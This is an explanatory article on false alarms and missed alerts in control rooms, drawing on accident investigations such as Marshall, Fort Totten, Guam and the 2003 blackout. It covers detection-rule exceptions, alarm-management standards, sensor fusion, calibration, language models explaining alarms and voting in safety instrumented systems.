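
The NTSB concluded that repeated harmless leak alarms had affected how staff interpreted the true ones. It also blamed poor teamwork, because the operators and their supervisor deferred to an analyst whose job was only to assess the alarm. The AI agents that Tsegai and colleagues tested have a similar job, and they also closed true alerts on weak evidence of a harmless cause.

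Enbridge had made the same mistake in 1991, when its staff blamed column separation and faulty instruments and pumped oil into a broken line in Minnesota for more than an hour. The company introduced the ten-minute rule after that accident.

Sending someone to look would have cost little compared with the damage. The cleanup at Marshall cost more than $767 million. If a visit cost $2,000 and would have saved a tenth of that sum, it was worth making whenever the chance of a rupture was above about 1 in 38,000. The 1991 cleanup cost $7.5 million, which gives a threshold of 1 in 375 under the same assumptions. Some leak alarms might not meet that threshold, but the chance of a rupture was surely above it once an hour of pumping had failed to restore the pressure.

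### Alarms that had become routine

On 22 June 2009, a Washington Metro train ran into the back of a stopped train near Fort Totten station, killing nine people. Metro detects trains by sending an electrical signal through each section of track. A train's wheels divert the signal, so a missing signal means the section is occupied. In one section, faulty equipment was producing a false copy of the signal, which made the section appear empty. The control system no longer detected the stopped train and commanded the train behind it to travel at 55 miles an hour.

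NTSB's *Collision of Two Washington Metropolitan Area Transit Authority Metrorail Trains* (2010) reports that the section of track where the trains collided had failed to detect almost every train for five days. These failures would have raised alarms in the control centre, but the centre received about 8,000 alarms a week, or one every 76 seconds, about sections that seemed wrongly occupied or wrongly empty. About 100 of the network's 3,000 sections produced most of these alarms. Metro classed them as minor, and the computer deleted any minor alarm that controllers left alone for 60 seconds.

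The NTSB wrote that so many alarms "would have thoroughly desensitized" the controllers. This is a reasonable inference, but the report gives no measurements of how controllers responded to alarms. It was also unclear what they were supposed to do when an alarm went off. The board concluded that nobody could have expected them to foresee the collision.

Metro's software also removed "ghost trains", false images that appeared on controllers' screens when track sections malfunctioned. If every section under a train registered as empty for 30 seconds, the software deleted the train from the screen without raising an alarm. This rule removed more than 1,000 ghost trains a week, but it could also remove a real train.

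If Metro had repaired the 100 or so worst sections, someone might have noticed an alarm that came back with nearly every train for five days. On 17 June, technicians had installed a new part in the section that triggered the alarm, and the test that Metro's procedures required would also have shown that the section wasn't detecting trains. Metro had developed a better test after near-collisions in 2005 but hadn't adopted it across the network.

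The driver of the moving train had good reason to trust the automatic controls, which regularly stopped and restarted her train to keep it clear of others. When they signaled her train to proceed, she would have assumed the track ahead was clear. She applied the emergency brake, but a curve and a fence had hidden the stopped train until it was too late to avoid a collision. The NTSB explains her trust by citing the experiment by Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, in which people overlooked the failures of a consistently reliable system.

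It is less clear whether routine alerts played a part in a more recent accident. On 29 January 2025, an Army helicopter and an airliner collided near Reagan Washington National Airport, killing all 67 people on board the two aircraft. The NTSB's *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington* (2026) attributes the collision to failures in airspace design, safety oversight and risk management. A conflict alert was sounding in the control tower about 20 seconds before the collision. The Washington Times (2026) reports that it was one of nearly half a dozen such alerts that evening.

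*Midair Collision Involving US Army PAT25 and PSA Airlines Flight 5342* (Wilson, 2026) lists visual separation, the conflict alert and the role of expectations among the human factors in the accident. The tower used visual separation, which makes pilots responsible for avoiding an aircraft they can see, but investigators said that the helicopter's crew may have been looking at a different aircraft. The controller responded to the danger by telling the helicopter to pass behind the jet, but he did not issue the formal safety alert that the situation called for.

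If the controller believed the crew could see the jet, he had a harmless explanation for the alert, as Enbridge's staff had for theirs. In that case, fewer false alerts earlier in the evening might not have changed his response.

### A warning that staff had switched off

Korean Air flight 801 hit a hill while approaching Guam's airport on 6 August 1997. The crash killed 228 of the 254 people on board, according to the FAA's *Boeing 747-300*. Guam's radar system included software that warns controllers when an aircraft is too low, but FAA staff had restricted it to a ring between 54 and 55 nautical miles away, so it covered less than 4% of the area within 55 nautical miles and none of the area near the airport.

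The NTSB's *Guam ARTS-11A MSAW Chronology* (1997) shows that staff deliberately restricted the warning to stop numerous nuisance alerts. They reportedly agreed to do so only until they found a better solution, but nobody documented the agreement. The restriction took effect in February 1995. An FAA evaluation noted it that July, but staff carried it over into a new version of the software in 1996.

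In a simulation described by the NTSB, the unrestricted software gave a warning 64 seconds before impact. The board found that this was enough time for the approach controller to call the tower and for the tower to warn the crew (reproduced in FAA, *KAL801 Findings*, 2022).

The crew's errors were the main cause. The captain descended below the permitted altitudes, and he did not respond properly when cockpit equipment announced the minimum altitude and the first officer called for him to abandon the landing. A warning from the tower might have persuaded him, but no one can be sure.

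The FAA restored the warning later that month and adjusted it to reduce false alerts, but it still produced an average of 18 nuisance alarms a day. If the warning had been active on the night of the crash, controllers might have been so used to nuisance alarms that they responded slowly to a real one.

The FAA then checked the same software at all 193 sites that used it. At Fayetteville, North Carolina, nobody had adapted the software's settings to a new radar. Test flights at 23 sites also revealed an area at Florence, South Carolina, where the warning was switched off without the FAA's knowledge.

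### A monitor that stopped without anyone noticing

Shortly after 2:14 pm on 14 August 2003, the alarm software in the control room of FirstEnergy, an Ohio electricity company, stopped working, and the operators didn't notice. At 3:05, 3:32 and 3:41 pm, three high-voltage lines touched overgrown trees and shut down. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *August 14th Blackout* reports that the lines were carrying 44%, 88% and 93% of their rated loads. As each line failed, the others carried more power. The blackout that followed left 50 million people without electricity, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Task Force Reports on Failures Behind Blackout*.

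A neighbouring company told FirstEnergy's operators that a line between the two networks had briefly shut down at 2:27 pm, but one of them dismissed the report as inaccurate or irrelevant because it didn't match his screens. A nuclear plant and two regional grid organisations also called about signs of trouble. If the operators had known that their alarms weren't working, they would have had much more reason to believe these callers.

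FirstEnergy's computer staff began work on the failing servers at 2:54 pm and finished restarting the main one at 3:08. Investigators found no sign that the staff told the operators about the servers. The staff didn't know that the alarms had stopped until an operator told them at 3:42, nearly an hour and a half after the alarms failed.

The regional grid coordinator, MISO, should have provided a second check. It received data about the first line, but its display showed a change in a circuit breaker's status rather than the loss of a line. Its staff didn't discover the loss until that evening. MISO's software for predicting overloads also wasn't producing results until 3:41 pm.

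The official reports differ on how much the alarm failure mattered. The task force's interim report, as quoted by IT World Canada, says the software failure "may have contributed significantly" to the blackout. *August 14, 2003, Blackout* (2004), by NERC, the organisation responsible for the grid's reliability, rejects "the alarm processor failed" as a cause and attributes the blackout to the decisions of people and organisations. Working alarms wouldn't have kept the trees away from the lines, but they would have alerted operators to the loss of the first line 36 minutes before the third was lost.

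Reducing false alarms can make a dead monitor harder to notice. If alarms arrive independently at an average rate of $\lambda$ an hour, the chance of receiving none in $t$ hours is

$$P(\text{no alarms})=e^{-\lambda t}$$

If a monitor averages ten alarms an hour, a silent hour would happen by chance only about once in 22,000 hours, so operators should suspect a fault. If it averages three alarms a day, any given hour has an 88% chance of being silent, and even a whole day has a 5% chance. Staff at a plant with few false alarms therefore need another way to tell whether the monitor is working.

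A monitor can also keep raising its usual number of alarms after it stops detecting threats reliably, as happened with the water-plant detector that Koistinen and colleagues readjusted.

### Which failures would fewer false alarms have prevented?

| Accident | Problem with the alarm | Time available | Would fewer false alarms have helped? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three Mile Island, 1979 | Overload | Over two hours until staff stopped the leak | Little, since most alarms were correct |
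| Milford Haven, 1994 | Overload | Several hours, with 275 alarms in the last 11 minutes | Probably little, since the plant really was in trouble |
| Guam, 1997 | Staff had switched it off | 64 seconds | Yes, by removing the reason to switch it off |
| FirstEnergy, 2003 | Unnoticed failure | 88 minutes until computer staff learned of it | No |
| Fort Totten, 2009 | Habituation | Five days | Probably, if someone had been responsible for the rest |
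| Marshall, 2010 | Harmless explanation | 17 hours | Perhaps, by making that explanation less familiar |
| Washington midair collision, 2025 | Unclear | About 20 seconds | Unclear |

The categories overlap. In the Fort Totten collision, the equipment that should have detected the train had also failed without anyone noticing. At Marshall, habit made the harmless explanation easier to accept.

In most of these accidents, staff had enough time to check the alarm, and at Marshall they had most of a day. They lacked a reason to doubt their first interpretation, or a clear duty to investigate, and more accurate detection would not have provided either.

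### What accident reports leave out

Investigators study accidents, so they see the true alarms that staff missed but few of the false alarms that staff rightly ignored. Enbridge's analysts received an average of 1.6 to 4.2 calls about leak alarms per 12-hour shift in 2010, or roughly 1,200 to 3,100 a year. If nearly all of those alarms were harmless, someone who dismissed every one would have been right at least about 99% of the time. The decisions at Marshall look much worse to a reader who sees only that night's alarms.

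True alarms that staff acted on are also missing, because the response may have prevented the accident that would have been investigated. These seven cases therefore show that each kind of failure can happen, but not how often. They also can't show whether control rooms with more false alarms have more accidents. That requires comparing different places, as the field studies of air traffic controllers and tornado warnings did, with mixed results.

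Investigators also know the outcome, which makes it easier to pick out the alarm that mattered. They usually find many things that went wrong. The NTSB lists 40 findings for Fort Totten, and the FAA reproduces 36 for Guam. Fewer false alarms might have prevented either accident, but so might a better track test at Fort Totten or a better-briefed pilot at Guam.

To estimate how often operators wrongly dismiss alarms, researchers would need a record of every alarm, its cause and how staff responded. Few accident reports contain such a record, but some companies store part of the data. Metro kept a history of which track sections had detected a train, and after the collision investigators used it to find that one section had been failing to detect trains for five days. Metro already had software that could search this history for such faults.

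## How can false alarms be reduced without hiding real threats?

New evidence, such as a reading from a second sensor, can remove most false alarms with little or no loss of real detections. Most of the usual remedies add no evidence and just suppress some of the alarms a monitor already raises, so some real threats go unreported. Suppressing alarms can still be worthwhile, because people respond better when they can keep up with the alarms they receive.

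### Exceptions that nobody removes

When a rule keeps firing at something harmless, engineers usually write an exception for that case. FAA staff did much the same at Guam, and their temporary restriction on the low-altitude warning was still in force when flight 801 crashed.

Exceptions in security software tend to last too. In *The Exclusion Ratchet*, Dhananjeyan and Kumaran traced nine years of changes to SigmaHQ, a public collection of about 3,100 rules that search computer logs for signs of an attack. Many organisations and security products copy these rules. Contributors added exceptions 1,642 times and removed them 304 times. An estimated 86.7% of exceptions were still in force after three years. The average number of exceptions per rule rose from less than 0.1 in the early years to about 0.57 by 2026.

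The researchers found these changes with software that compares each version of a rule with the next. When one of them checked a sample by hand, 83% of the additions were real, so the true number of additions is probably closer to 1,360. The software also made mistakes about withdrawals, so the ratio of about five to one is more reliable than either count.

One rule raises an alert when a program loads a Windows component for making backup copies of a disk. Ransomware does this just before it encrypts files, but so does ordinary backup software. Contributors have written 27 exceptions into the rule, and 24 remain; the other three were replaced with slightly different versions. Two of the exceptions prevent alerts for every program in the main folders for installed software. The maintainer asked users in a comment to replace the folder with the specific programs they run, but the published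 version hasn't changed in three and a half years.

Dhananjeyan and Kumaran suggest that exceptions last because nothing prompts anyone to review them. Analysts look at a rule when it produces a useless alert, and an exception stops those alerts. The timing fits this explanation, since 76% of withdrawals came within a year and almost none after two. Contributors were also no more likely to withdraw an exception when its rule was the only one covering a method of attack. Of 71 such exceptions, 63 (89%) remained, compared with 1,093 of 1,268 others (86%), although 71 is too few to reveal a small difference.

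An old exception may still be correct, since backup software that was harmless in 2022 is probably harmless now. But the exception becomes a blind spot if an attacker can make an attack match it. Many exceptions name a file or folder, and a program without special privileges could match 64.1% of these by using the right name or location. The study didn't examine whether any attackers had done this.

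These rules cover office computers and servers, and the percentages may differ in plants, where software changes less often. But the proposed explanation applies to any alarm. At Guam, too, nobody had a reason to check the warning's settings, because it never sounded.

Dhananjeyan and Kumaran recommend giving each exception an expiry or review date, so that keeping it requires a decision. They would start any review with the exceptions that are both broad and easy for an attacker to satisfy, which account for 657 of the 5,336 file and folder names they examined.

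### Alarm-management standards

Control room operators can already make temporary exceptions by shelving an alarm, which hides it until a timer runs out. If a crew needs eight hours to repair a pump, the operator can shelve the pump's low-pressure alarm for that long. The average SigmaHQ exception, by contrast, was in force for 978 of its first 1,095 days.

Three documents guide alarm management in process plants: the American standard ISA-18.2, the international standard IEC 62682, and EEMUA 191, an industrial equipment users' association guide now in its fourth edition (EEMUA, 2024). Under these documents, an alarm should indicate a problem that requires the operator to act. In a process called rationalisation, a team of operators and engineers reviews each alarm, records why it exists and how urgent it is, and decides whether to keep it.

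IChemE Safety Centre's *Lead Process Safety Metrics Alarm Rationalisation* (2021) lists the main alarm targets and defines an alarm flood as more than ten alarms in ten minutes.

| Measure | Target | Poor |
|---|---|---|
| Average alarms per operator console in ten minutes | About 1 | More than 2 |
| Most alarms in any ten minutes | 10 or fewer | More than 20 |
| Share of time in a flood | Under 1% | Over 2.5% |
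| Alarms that have stayed on for a long time, such as a day | Fewer than 5 | More than 20 |

The target average is based on the ten minutes that the guidance allows an operator to investigate an alarm, act and check whether the action worked. The trade magazine Chemical Engineering describes about 150 alarms a day as workable, but its *Facts at your Fingertips* reports that thousands a day are common in chemical plants. In the last 11 minutes before the Milford Haven explosion, each operator received alarms at a rate of about 125 every ten minutes, more than 12 times the target maximum.

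The IChemE Safety Centre suggests starting with the few alarms that repeat most often. At Washington Metro, repairing the worst track sections would have removed most of the alarms without hiding anything, because the monitor would have stayed just as sensitive.

However, the targets limit how many alarms an operator receives without distinguishing true alarms from false ones. A plant with one false alarm every ten minutes and no true ones would still meet the target for the average alarm rate. The guidance also gives no data on whether plants that meet the targets have fewer accidents.

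Companies may not follow the standards closely. The standards suggest giving high priority to about 5% of alarms, but Hills's student dissertation on two companies found five to six times that share.

### Raising a threshold or adding a second source

A plant can also meet an alarm target by raising its detectors' thresholds, but then it will miss more attacks. Suppose a detector makes a decision every 30 seconds and flags 80% of moments under attack and 1% of normal ones. Suppose its scores follow bell curves of equal width in both conditions. The table compares raising the threshold with adding a second source that flags 90% of attack moments and 1% of normal ones, and whose errors are independent of the first detector's.

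| Change | False alarms a day | Attack moments flagged |
|---|---|---|
| None | 29 | 80% |
| Raise the threshold | 2.9 | 53% |
| Raise it further | 0.29 | 29% |
| Require both sources to raise an alarm | 0.29 | 72% |
| Add up the evidence from both sources | 0.29 | 86% |

In each of the last three rows, the plant gets about two false alarms a week. If it reaches that level by raising the threshold, it loses nearly two thirds of its detections. If it requires both sources to agree, its detection rate is 0.8 × 0.9, or 72%, which is still lower than at the start. But if it combines the two scores before applying a threshold, it catches more attacks than it did at the start, with a hundredth of the false alarms, because a strong signal from one source can make up for a weak signal from the other.

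A filter can reduce false alarms without missing more real threats if it uses evidence the monitor didn't have. *Limiting the Impact of Stealthy Attacks on Industrial Control Systems* (Urbina, Giraldo and colleagues, 2016) plots a curve for each detector, with the time between false alarms on one axis and the damage an undetected attacker could do on the other. Changing a detector's threshold moves it along its curve, trading false alarms against damage. A better detector has a lower curve, so an undetected attacker can do less damage at the same rate of false alarms.

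The benefit depends on how independent the second source is. Suppose the same harmless events disturb both sources, so that half of the first detector's false alarms also set off the second. Requiring both sources to agree would then leave about 14 false alarms a day and catch 72% of attack moments. Raising the first detector's threshold to reach the same false alarm rate would also catch 72%, so the second source would add nothing.

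Attackers can also exploit a rule that requires two sources to agree before an alarm sounds, because they need to fool only one of them to prevent it. A second source is most useful if attackers would have to break into it separately. The University of Glasgow's *Data Driven Anomaly Detection and Explainability* points out that an attack on an industrial plant can show up in network traffic or in physical measurements, so monitoring both is one way to get a second source. Safety systems in which several sensors vote before equipment shuts down use the same idea.

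### Checks against physical laws

Physical laws can provide new evidence from sensors a plant already has. The water level in a tank can change only if water enters or leaves:

$$A\,\frac{\Delta h}{\Delta t}=q_{\text{in}}-q_{\text{out}}$$

Here $A$ is the area of the tank's floor, $\Delta h$ is the change in level during the time $\Delta t$, and the two $q$ terms are the flows in and out. If the floor covers 2 square metres and 10 more litres flow in each second than flow out, the level should rise 5 mm a second. If the level reading hasn't moved after a minute, it is about 300 mm lower than expected. The tank may be leaking, or one of the readings may be wrong.

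The worn pump that caused many false alarms on the imaginary tank would not have affected this check, because the balance uses the measured outflow, which falls as the pump wears. The check might also expose an attacker who replays old level readings, because those readings would conflict with the live flow readings. An attacker who replayed matching recordings from all three sensors would still pass the check.

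Shi and colleagues tested five detectors on SWaT. GeCo, the only one with a model of the physical process, caught fewer attack moments than the others, but its alarms were much stronger evidence of an attack. The results in *Detect First, Explain Later* are less clear. Its detector uses hand-written rules, for example that an open valve should increase the flow and that inflow should match the change in a tank's level. It raises an alarm only if violations persist, so an alarm came an average of 77 time steps after an attack began. On five recordings from the HAI testbed, it raised 20 false alarms. Isolation Forest, a standard method that looks for readings that are easy to separate from the rest, raised 328, and an autoencoder raised 723. The paper makes the gap look larger because it appears to compare the new detector's average of four per recording with totals for the other two.

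The rules also caught only 57% of attacks, compared with 98% for Isolation Forest and 100% for the autoencoder. Because each detector ran at a single setting, these figures don't show whether the rules gave a better trade-off between false alarms and missed attacks or only a stricter threshold. On BATADAL, a dataset from a water distribution network, the rules and the autoencoder each caught 60% of attacks, but the rules raised 21 false alarms and the autoencoder only two. The researchers had not adapted the rules to that network, so a fair test would need rules written for it.

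Writing such rules takes work. Fung, Zeng and Bauer (2024) note in *Attributions for ML-based ICS Anomaly Detection* that physical models require a strong understanding of the system and suit systems that closely follow physical laws, such as power grids. *Detect First, Explain Later* argues that engineers can reuse rules for common parts such as tanks and valves, so the effort should grow more slowly than the number of sensors.

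### Calibrating thresholds and probabilities

Calibration can mean setting a threshold that gives a known false-positive rate. One simple way is to collect 999 scores from normal operation that played no part in training, and put the threshold at the highest of them. The next normal score is equally likely to take any place in the ranking of all 1,000, so it has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being the highest and causing a false alarm. More generally, if the threshold is the $k$-th highest of $n$ normal scores, then

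$$\text{false-positive rate}=\frac{k}{n+1}$$

This holds whether or not the scores follow a bell curve. Axelsson wanted a false alarm rate of 1 in 100,000. A detector that outputs a decision every 30 seconds would need about 35 days of normal data to reach that rate, and more in practice because neighbouring readings resemble each other.

The formula assumes that the plant will keep operating much as it did when it collected the scores. Drift breaks that assumption, as it did for the neural networks on the SWaT recordings. Shi and colleagues warn that their test for when to update a detector's reference data can signal an unnecessary update or miss a necessary one, and they recommend controlled comparisons before anyone changes a working monitor.

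Even a perfectly calibrated alarm threshold doesn't guarantee that a monitor will miss few attacks. A monitor that scored readings at random could meet its false-alarm target exactly and still detect attacks no better than chance.

Calibration can also mean converting scores into accurate probabilities, so that about 20% of the alarms marked "20%" are real. Engineers do this by comparing past scores with known outcomes. The result depends on how common threats were in those past cases. Suppose half of those cases were attacks and an alarm is marked 90%, which means odds of 9 to 1. At a plant where one case in 10,000 is an attack, the same evidence gives odds of about 9 to 10,000, or a probability of about 0.09%.

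Chowdhury and Tanvir (2026), in *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage*, use a rule like the earlier one for acting on alarms. They send an alert to an investigator if its calibrated probability of being a real threat is high enough to justify the risk of a false alarm. They assumed that a miss is ten times as bad as a false alarm, which puts the threshold at 1 in 11, or about 9%. In simulations on office-network data, this rule led to far less total harm from misses and false alarms than one that imitated an analyst who investigates only alerts marked 70% or higher.

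Much of that improvement could come from the lower threshold alone. Investigating everything that scores above 9% will miss fewer attacks than starting at 70%, even if the scores are poorly calibrated. The simulations also included no analysts, so they don't show how people would respond to the calibrated numbers.

### Graded alarms

Graded alarms show the operator how likely a threat is, for example with yellow for a weak warning, amber for a stronger one and red for a probable threat. With a single alarm on the imaginary tank, the warning would be the same for a score of 3.4 as for a score of 18. Grades preserve that difference, though they add no new evidence.

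An experiment with 60 students used the same simulated chemical plant as Manzey and colleagues to measure how such grades affect people's decisions. Thirty percent of the containers were faulty, and the students couldn't check an alarm before responding. All four alarm systems had the same underlying ability to tell faulty containers from good ones.

| Alarm system | Share of alerts that were true |
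|---|---|
| One alarm, low threshold | 43% |
| One alarm, high threshold | 69% |
| Two grades | 88% red, 29% yellow |
| Three grades | 88% red, 50% amber, 18% yellow |

Students with the high-threshold alarm let the fewest faulty containers through, even though that alarm missed the most faults. This is partly because most students with the low-threshold alarm responded to only some of its alerts. Among 100 containers, 30 of them faulty, the low-threshold alarm would flag about 29 faulty containers and 38 good ones, while the high-threshold alarm would flag about 22 faulty and 10 good. Someone who responded to a random 43% of the low-threshold alerts would catch about 12 faulty containers, compared with about 22 for someone who responded to every high-threshold alert.

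Three grades also led to more accurate decisions than the low-threshold alarm, but two grades brought no statistically significant improvement. Ten of the 14 students with three grades ignored nearly all yellow warnings, and half treated amber like red. In effect, many of them used the graded system as a single high-threshold alarm.

A higher alarm threshold can reduce the number of threats that people miss, even though the detector misses more. This improvement was measured in a setting where faults were common and missing one was no worse than making a needless repair. If real attacks are so rare that nearly every alarm is false at any practical threshold, operators may still ignore the alarms that remain. The benefit would probably also be smaller where operators can check alarms, because people ignore fewer alarms when they can check them.

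### Raw data and explanations

Operators can make such checks if they have the raw data. The alarm screen for the imaginary tank could show the level next to the flow readings and the valve position, with a camera view of the gauge. The best evidence for this approach comes from the chemical-plant experiments, in which participants who could check an alarm rarely ignored it unless they had too much other work. However, readings falsified by an attacker could wrongly reassure the operator, so at least one source should be outside the attacker's control.

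For *Adopting AI to Protect Industrial Control Systems*, Fung, Zeng and Bauer (2025) interviewed 18 practitioners who protect these systems. The practitioners often had more trouble with the work that follows detection, such as finding the cause of an alarm, than with detection itself. From the interviews, Fung and colleagues also identified obstacles to using AI, including limited data collection and low trust in vendors' technology. They recommend interactive pilot projects in which operators can see how a model works. An earlier poster on the interviews, *Detecting, Explaining, and Managing Anomalies in Industrial Control Systems (ICS)* (Fung, Zeng and Bauer, 2024), also listed regulatory requirements among the obstacles.

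False alarms may add to distrust of monitors. In interviews for *How Industry Tackles Anomalies during Runtime* (2024), three industrial participants said they had started ignoring emails about possible anomalies after receiving false ones. Half the participants preferred rule-based monitoring, partly because established tools for it were widely available.

One way to explain an alarm is to name the sensor or valve that contributed most to it. In 2024, Fung and colleagues tested eight methods of doing this on the output of five detectors, using 47 real attacks on two water testbeds and many simulated attacks. They checked whether each method identified the part that the attacker had manipulated. Earlier studies had reported good results, but one evaluated only ten of the 32 attacks in its dataset and another evaluated only two attacks.

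On the larger set, the explanations were often wrong when an operator would need them. Detectors tended to raise an alarm either as soon as an attack began or long afterwards, and the explanation methods were inaccurate at both points. They also worked poorly for attacks on equipment with only a few settings, such as a valve that is either open or closed. Combining several methods worked better than using any single one. Fung and colleagues suggest using the explanations for work that isn't urgent, such as reviewing past incidents.

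Researchers at the University of Bristol tried four methods of explaining alarms from two detectors trained on SWaT data, to help operators verify an alarm before acting on it. Communications of the ACM's *Detecting/Explaining Industrial Hacks* reports that together the two detectors flagged 40 of 41 attacks. Using both catches more attacks, but operators also receive the false alarms from both. In a 2024 statement, the university said the team was also developing a score for how correct and confident the explanations seemed, though an explanation can seem correct and still be wrong. Neither the article nor the statement reports a test of whether the explanations helped operators make better decisions.

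### Language models that explain alarms

Language models can turn a list of broken rules into a readable explanation. In *Detect First, Explain Later*, the model receives only a summary of which rules were broken and for how long, and its answer must cite them by number so that the operator can check it. The model does not determine whether the alarm goes off. Adding it barely changed the F1 score on the HAI recordings, from 0.310 to 0.309, so any reduction in false alarms came from the rules.

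The same team gave a language model a larger role in another system. In *Systematic Integration of Digital Twins and Constrained LLMs*, Kampourakis, Gkioulos and Katsikas (2026) wrote rules for four patterns in SWaT data, such as a valve that switches rapidly or several sensors that freeze together. If no rule matches, the language model assesses the data, and a filter rejects physically implausible answers. The rules describe how readings usually behave under attack and don't include a model of the plant's physics.

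This system found all four attacks in a stretch of 1,400 readings and raised no false alarms, while Isolation Forest found one attack and raised 273. But the researchers had tuned the rules to SWaT and tested them on only the four kinds of attack the rules were written for. Zero false alarms in about 1,200 normal readings is also consistent with a false-positive rate of up to 0.25%, or 216 false alarms a day at one reading a second. In a longer run of 10,000 readings, the system raised alarms in two other places, which the researchers judged to be real abnormal behaviour.

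Replacing one language model with another did not change the final results, which suggests that the results depended mostly on the rules. Neither of the team's papers tested whether the explanations helped operators.

In Bono's trial of the phishing agent, analysts who saw the agent's verdicts and reasons cleared more harmless emails but missed more threats. A convincing explanation of a wrong verdict could similarly lead control room operators to miss a real threat.

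Analysts can also judge an alarm correctly without knowing what caused it. Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese (2026), in *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?*, showed six cases from a European security operations centre to 12 of its analysts. The analysts correctly judged whether an alarm was true or false in 83% of their answers, but only 39% of their explanations gave the actual cause. Neither experience nor confidence predicted correct explanations. The study covers a single office-security team, so the percentages may not apply elsewhere. Analysts who mistake the cause of a false alarm may write an exception that matches the wrong cause, which would leave the false alarms in place and open an unnecessary blind spot.

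## When should a monitor act by itself instead of warning a person?

A monitor should act by itself when a person couldn't respond in time and when delay would do more harm than the monitor's mistakes. Industrial safety systems can meet these conditions because they act only when enough of their sensors agree, and they rarely shut a plant down unnecessarily. The AI detectors tested so far raise far too many false alarms to do the same job.

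### What a delay costs

An earthquake's strongest shaking travels about 3.5 km a second. Suppose sensors recognise a large earthquake five seconds after it starts, and a train is 70 km away, moving at 80 metres a second. The shaking will reach the train 15 seconds later. If the brakes come on automatically and slow the train by one metre a second every second, it will be moving at 65 metres a second when the shaking arrives, with a third less kinetic energy. If a dispatcher needs ten seconds to read the warning and press a button, the train will have lost only 12% of its kinetic energy.

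A needless stop delays passengers, but other automatic shutdowns are more disruptive. Parrino, Ajenjo and colleagues (2026), in *What Streaming Anomaly Detection Finds (and Misses) in Industrial Time Series*, describe the effects of a scram, the automatic shutdown of a nuclear reactor: the plant stops generating, restarting takes time, and specialised teams have to work on site. False shutdowns can also make a plant less safe. Ye (2020), in *Deriving Spurious Trip Rate Formulae*, notes that people make mistakes while restarting equipment, and that operators who lose trust in a safety system may bypass it, much as FAA staff restricted the low-altitude warning at Guam.

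The earlier rule for acting on an alarm can be extended to cover delay. Let $p$ be the probability that the threat is real, $C$ the cost of a needless shutdown, and $D$ the extra damage a real threat does while a person decides. If the person always decides correctly, automatic action is cheaper on average when

$$\frac{p}{1-p}>\frac{C}{D}$$

For the detector with 10,500 false alarms per true one, if a shutdown costs $100,000, automatic action is justified only if waiting for a person would add more than $1 billion of damage. That threshold is lower if the person sometimes dismisses real threats.

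### Failing to act, and acting for no reason

Ye gives the example of a gas pipeline whose downstream section can withstand only 48 bar. Three sensors measure the pressure. If at least two of them read 48 bar or more, a small computer closes two valves, either of which can stop the gas. Engineers call this a safety instrumented system, and they keep it separate from the ordinary controls.

*TPK4120*, a set of lecture notes by Vatn (2022), defines a demand as an event that requires the system to act. The probability of failure on demand is the probability that the system is unable to act at a given moment. A spurious trip is an activation without a demand. Failures on demand correspond to a monitor's misses, and spurious trips correspond to its false alarms.

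Many failures that prevent action stay hidden. A pressure sensor stuck at a normal reading appears to work until someone tests it or the pressure rises. If hidden faults occur at a rate $\lambda$ and staff test the sensor at intervals of $\tau$, the probability of a hidden fault rises from zero just after one test to about $\lambda\tau$ just before the next, and averages about $\lambda\tau/2$.

Suppose each sensor develops a hidden fault once in 50 years on average, and staff test all the sensors once a year. Each sensor also gives a false reading of danger once in ten years (the rate $s$), and staff take a day ($r$) to repair it. The table applies formulas from Vatn and Ye to four arrangements, assuming that the sensors fail independently.

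| Sensors that must agree | Probability of failure on demand | Result | Rate of spurious trips | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One sensor alone | $\lambda\tau/2$ | 1% | $s$ | One in 10 years |
| One out of two | $(\lambda\tau)^2/3$ | 0.013% | $2s$ | One in 5 years |
| Two out of two | $\lambda\tau$ | 2% | $2s^2r$ | One in 18,000 years |
| Two out of three | $(\lambda\tau)^2$ | 0.04% | $6s^2r$ | One in 6,100 years |

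With one-out-of-two voting, either sensor can shut the plant down. Kenexis' *Comparison of 2oo3 voting and 2oo2 voting* (2018) compares this to two switches in series, either of which can break the circuit. The system fails to shut the plant down when needed only if both sensors have hidden faults, but it has twice as many chances to shut it down needlessly. If both sensors must agree, a needless shutdown requires a second false reading during the day it takes to repair the first sensor, but a hidden fault in either sensor disables the protection.

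Two-out-of-three voting does well on both measures. One sensor can fail in either direction without causing a spurious trip or preventing a necessary one.

Ye says safety engineers often neglect spurious trips. The international standard IEC 61511 requires a maximum spurious trip rate for each safety function but gives no formula for calculating one.

### Shared causes of failure

The figures of 6,100 and 18,000 years are too high because sensors often fail together. A technician might calibrate all three with the same faulty instrument, or cold weather might freeze all their pipes. Engineers call these common-cause failures. In the usual model, a fraction $\beta$ of each sensor's failures comes from causes that affect every sensor at once.

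Here are the same four arrangements with $\beta$ at 10%:

| Sensors that must agree | Probability of failure on demand | Spurious trips |
|---|---|---|
| One sensor alone | 1% | One in 10 years |
| One out of two | 0.11% | One in 5.3 years |
| Two out of two | 1.9% | One in 100 years |
| Two out of three | 0.13% | One in 99 years |

When failures can have shared causes, two-out-of-three voting makes spurious trips ten times rarer than with one sensor, compared with about 600 times rarer when failures are independent. Its advantage in failures on demand falls from a factor of 25 to about eight. Adding more sensors would hardly help, because the shared causes alone limit the improvement to a factor of $1/\beta$, or ten.

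Shared failures would also lower the system's safety rating. The standard IEC 61508 grades safety functions from level 1 to level 4, the most reliable. If only the sensors could fail, two-out-of-three voting would reach level 3 (a 0.01% to 0.1% chance of failing when needed) with independent failures, but only level 2 (0.1% to 1%) with shared ones.

Even these results may be optimistic, because a shared cause that disables any two of the three sensors makes the vote fail. A Norwegian method that Vatn describes therefore doubles the contribution from shared causes for this arrangement, which gives a 0.23% probability of failure on demand and one spurious trip in 50 years.

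In *Common Cause Failures in Safety Instrumented Systems*, Hauge, Hoem and colleagues (2015) estimated $\beta$ from about 12,000 maintenance records at six oil and gas installations. They suggested values of 11% to 20% for the main kinds of safety equipment, compared with 5% to 7% in an earlier handbook. For pressure, level, temperature and flow sensors they suggested 15%, which would limit the benefit of extra sensors to a factor of about seven. The values varied a lot between installations, some of which had no shared failures in certain equipment groups, so a plant can't simply adopt the average. The values also come from hidden faults, and the share for spurious trips may differ.

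### Do AI models fail together?

Three copies of one AI detector reading the same data would give the same answer, so voting among them would not catch an error. A software fault exists in every copy, and the same event triggers it in all of them. *GURU* (2026), which proposes an AI system for reactor control, cites a study for the US nuclear regulator that found such shared faults to be the main common-cause concern in digital controls.

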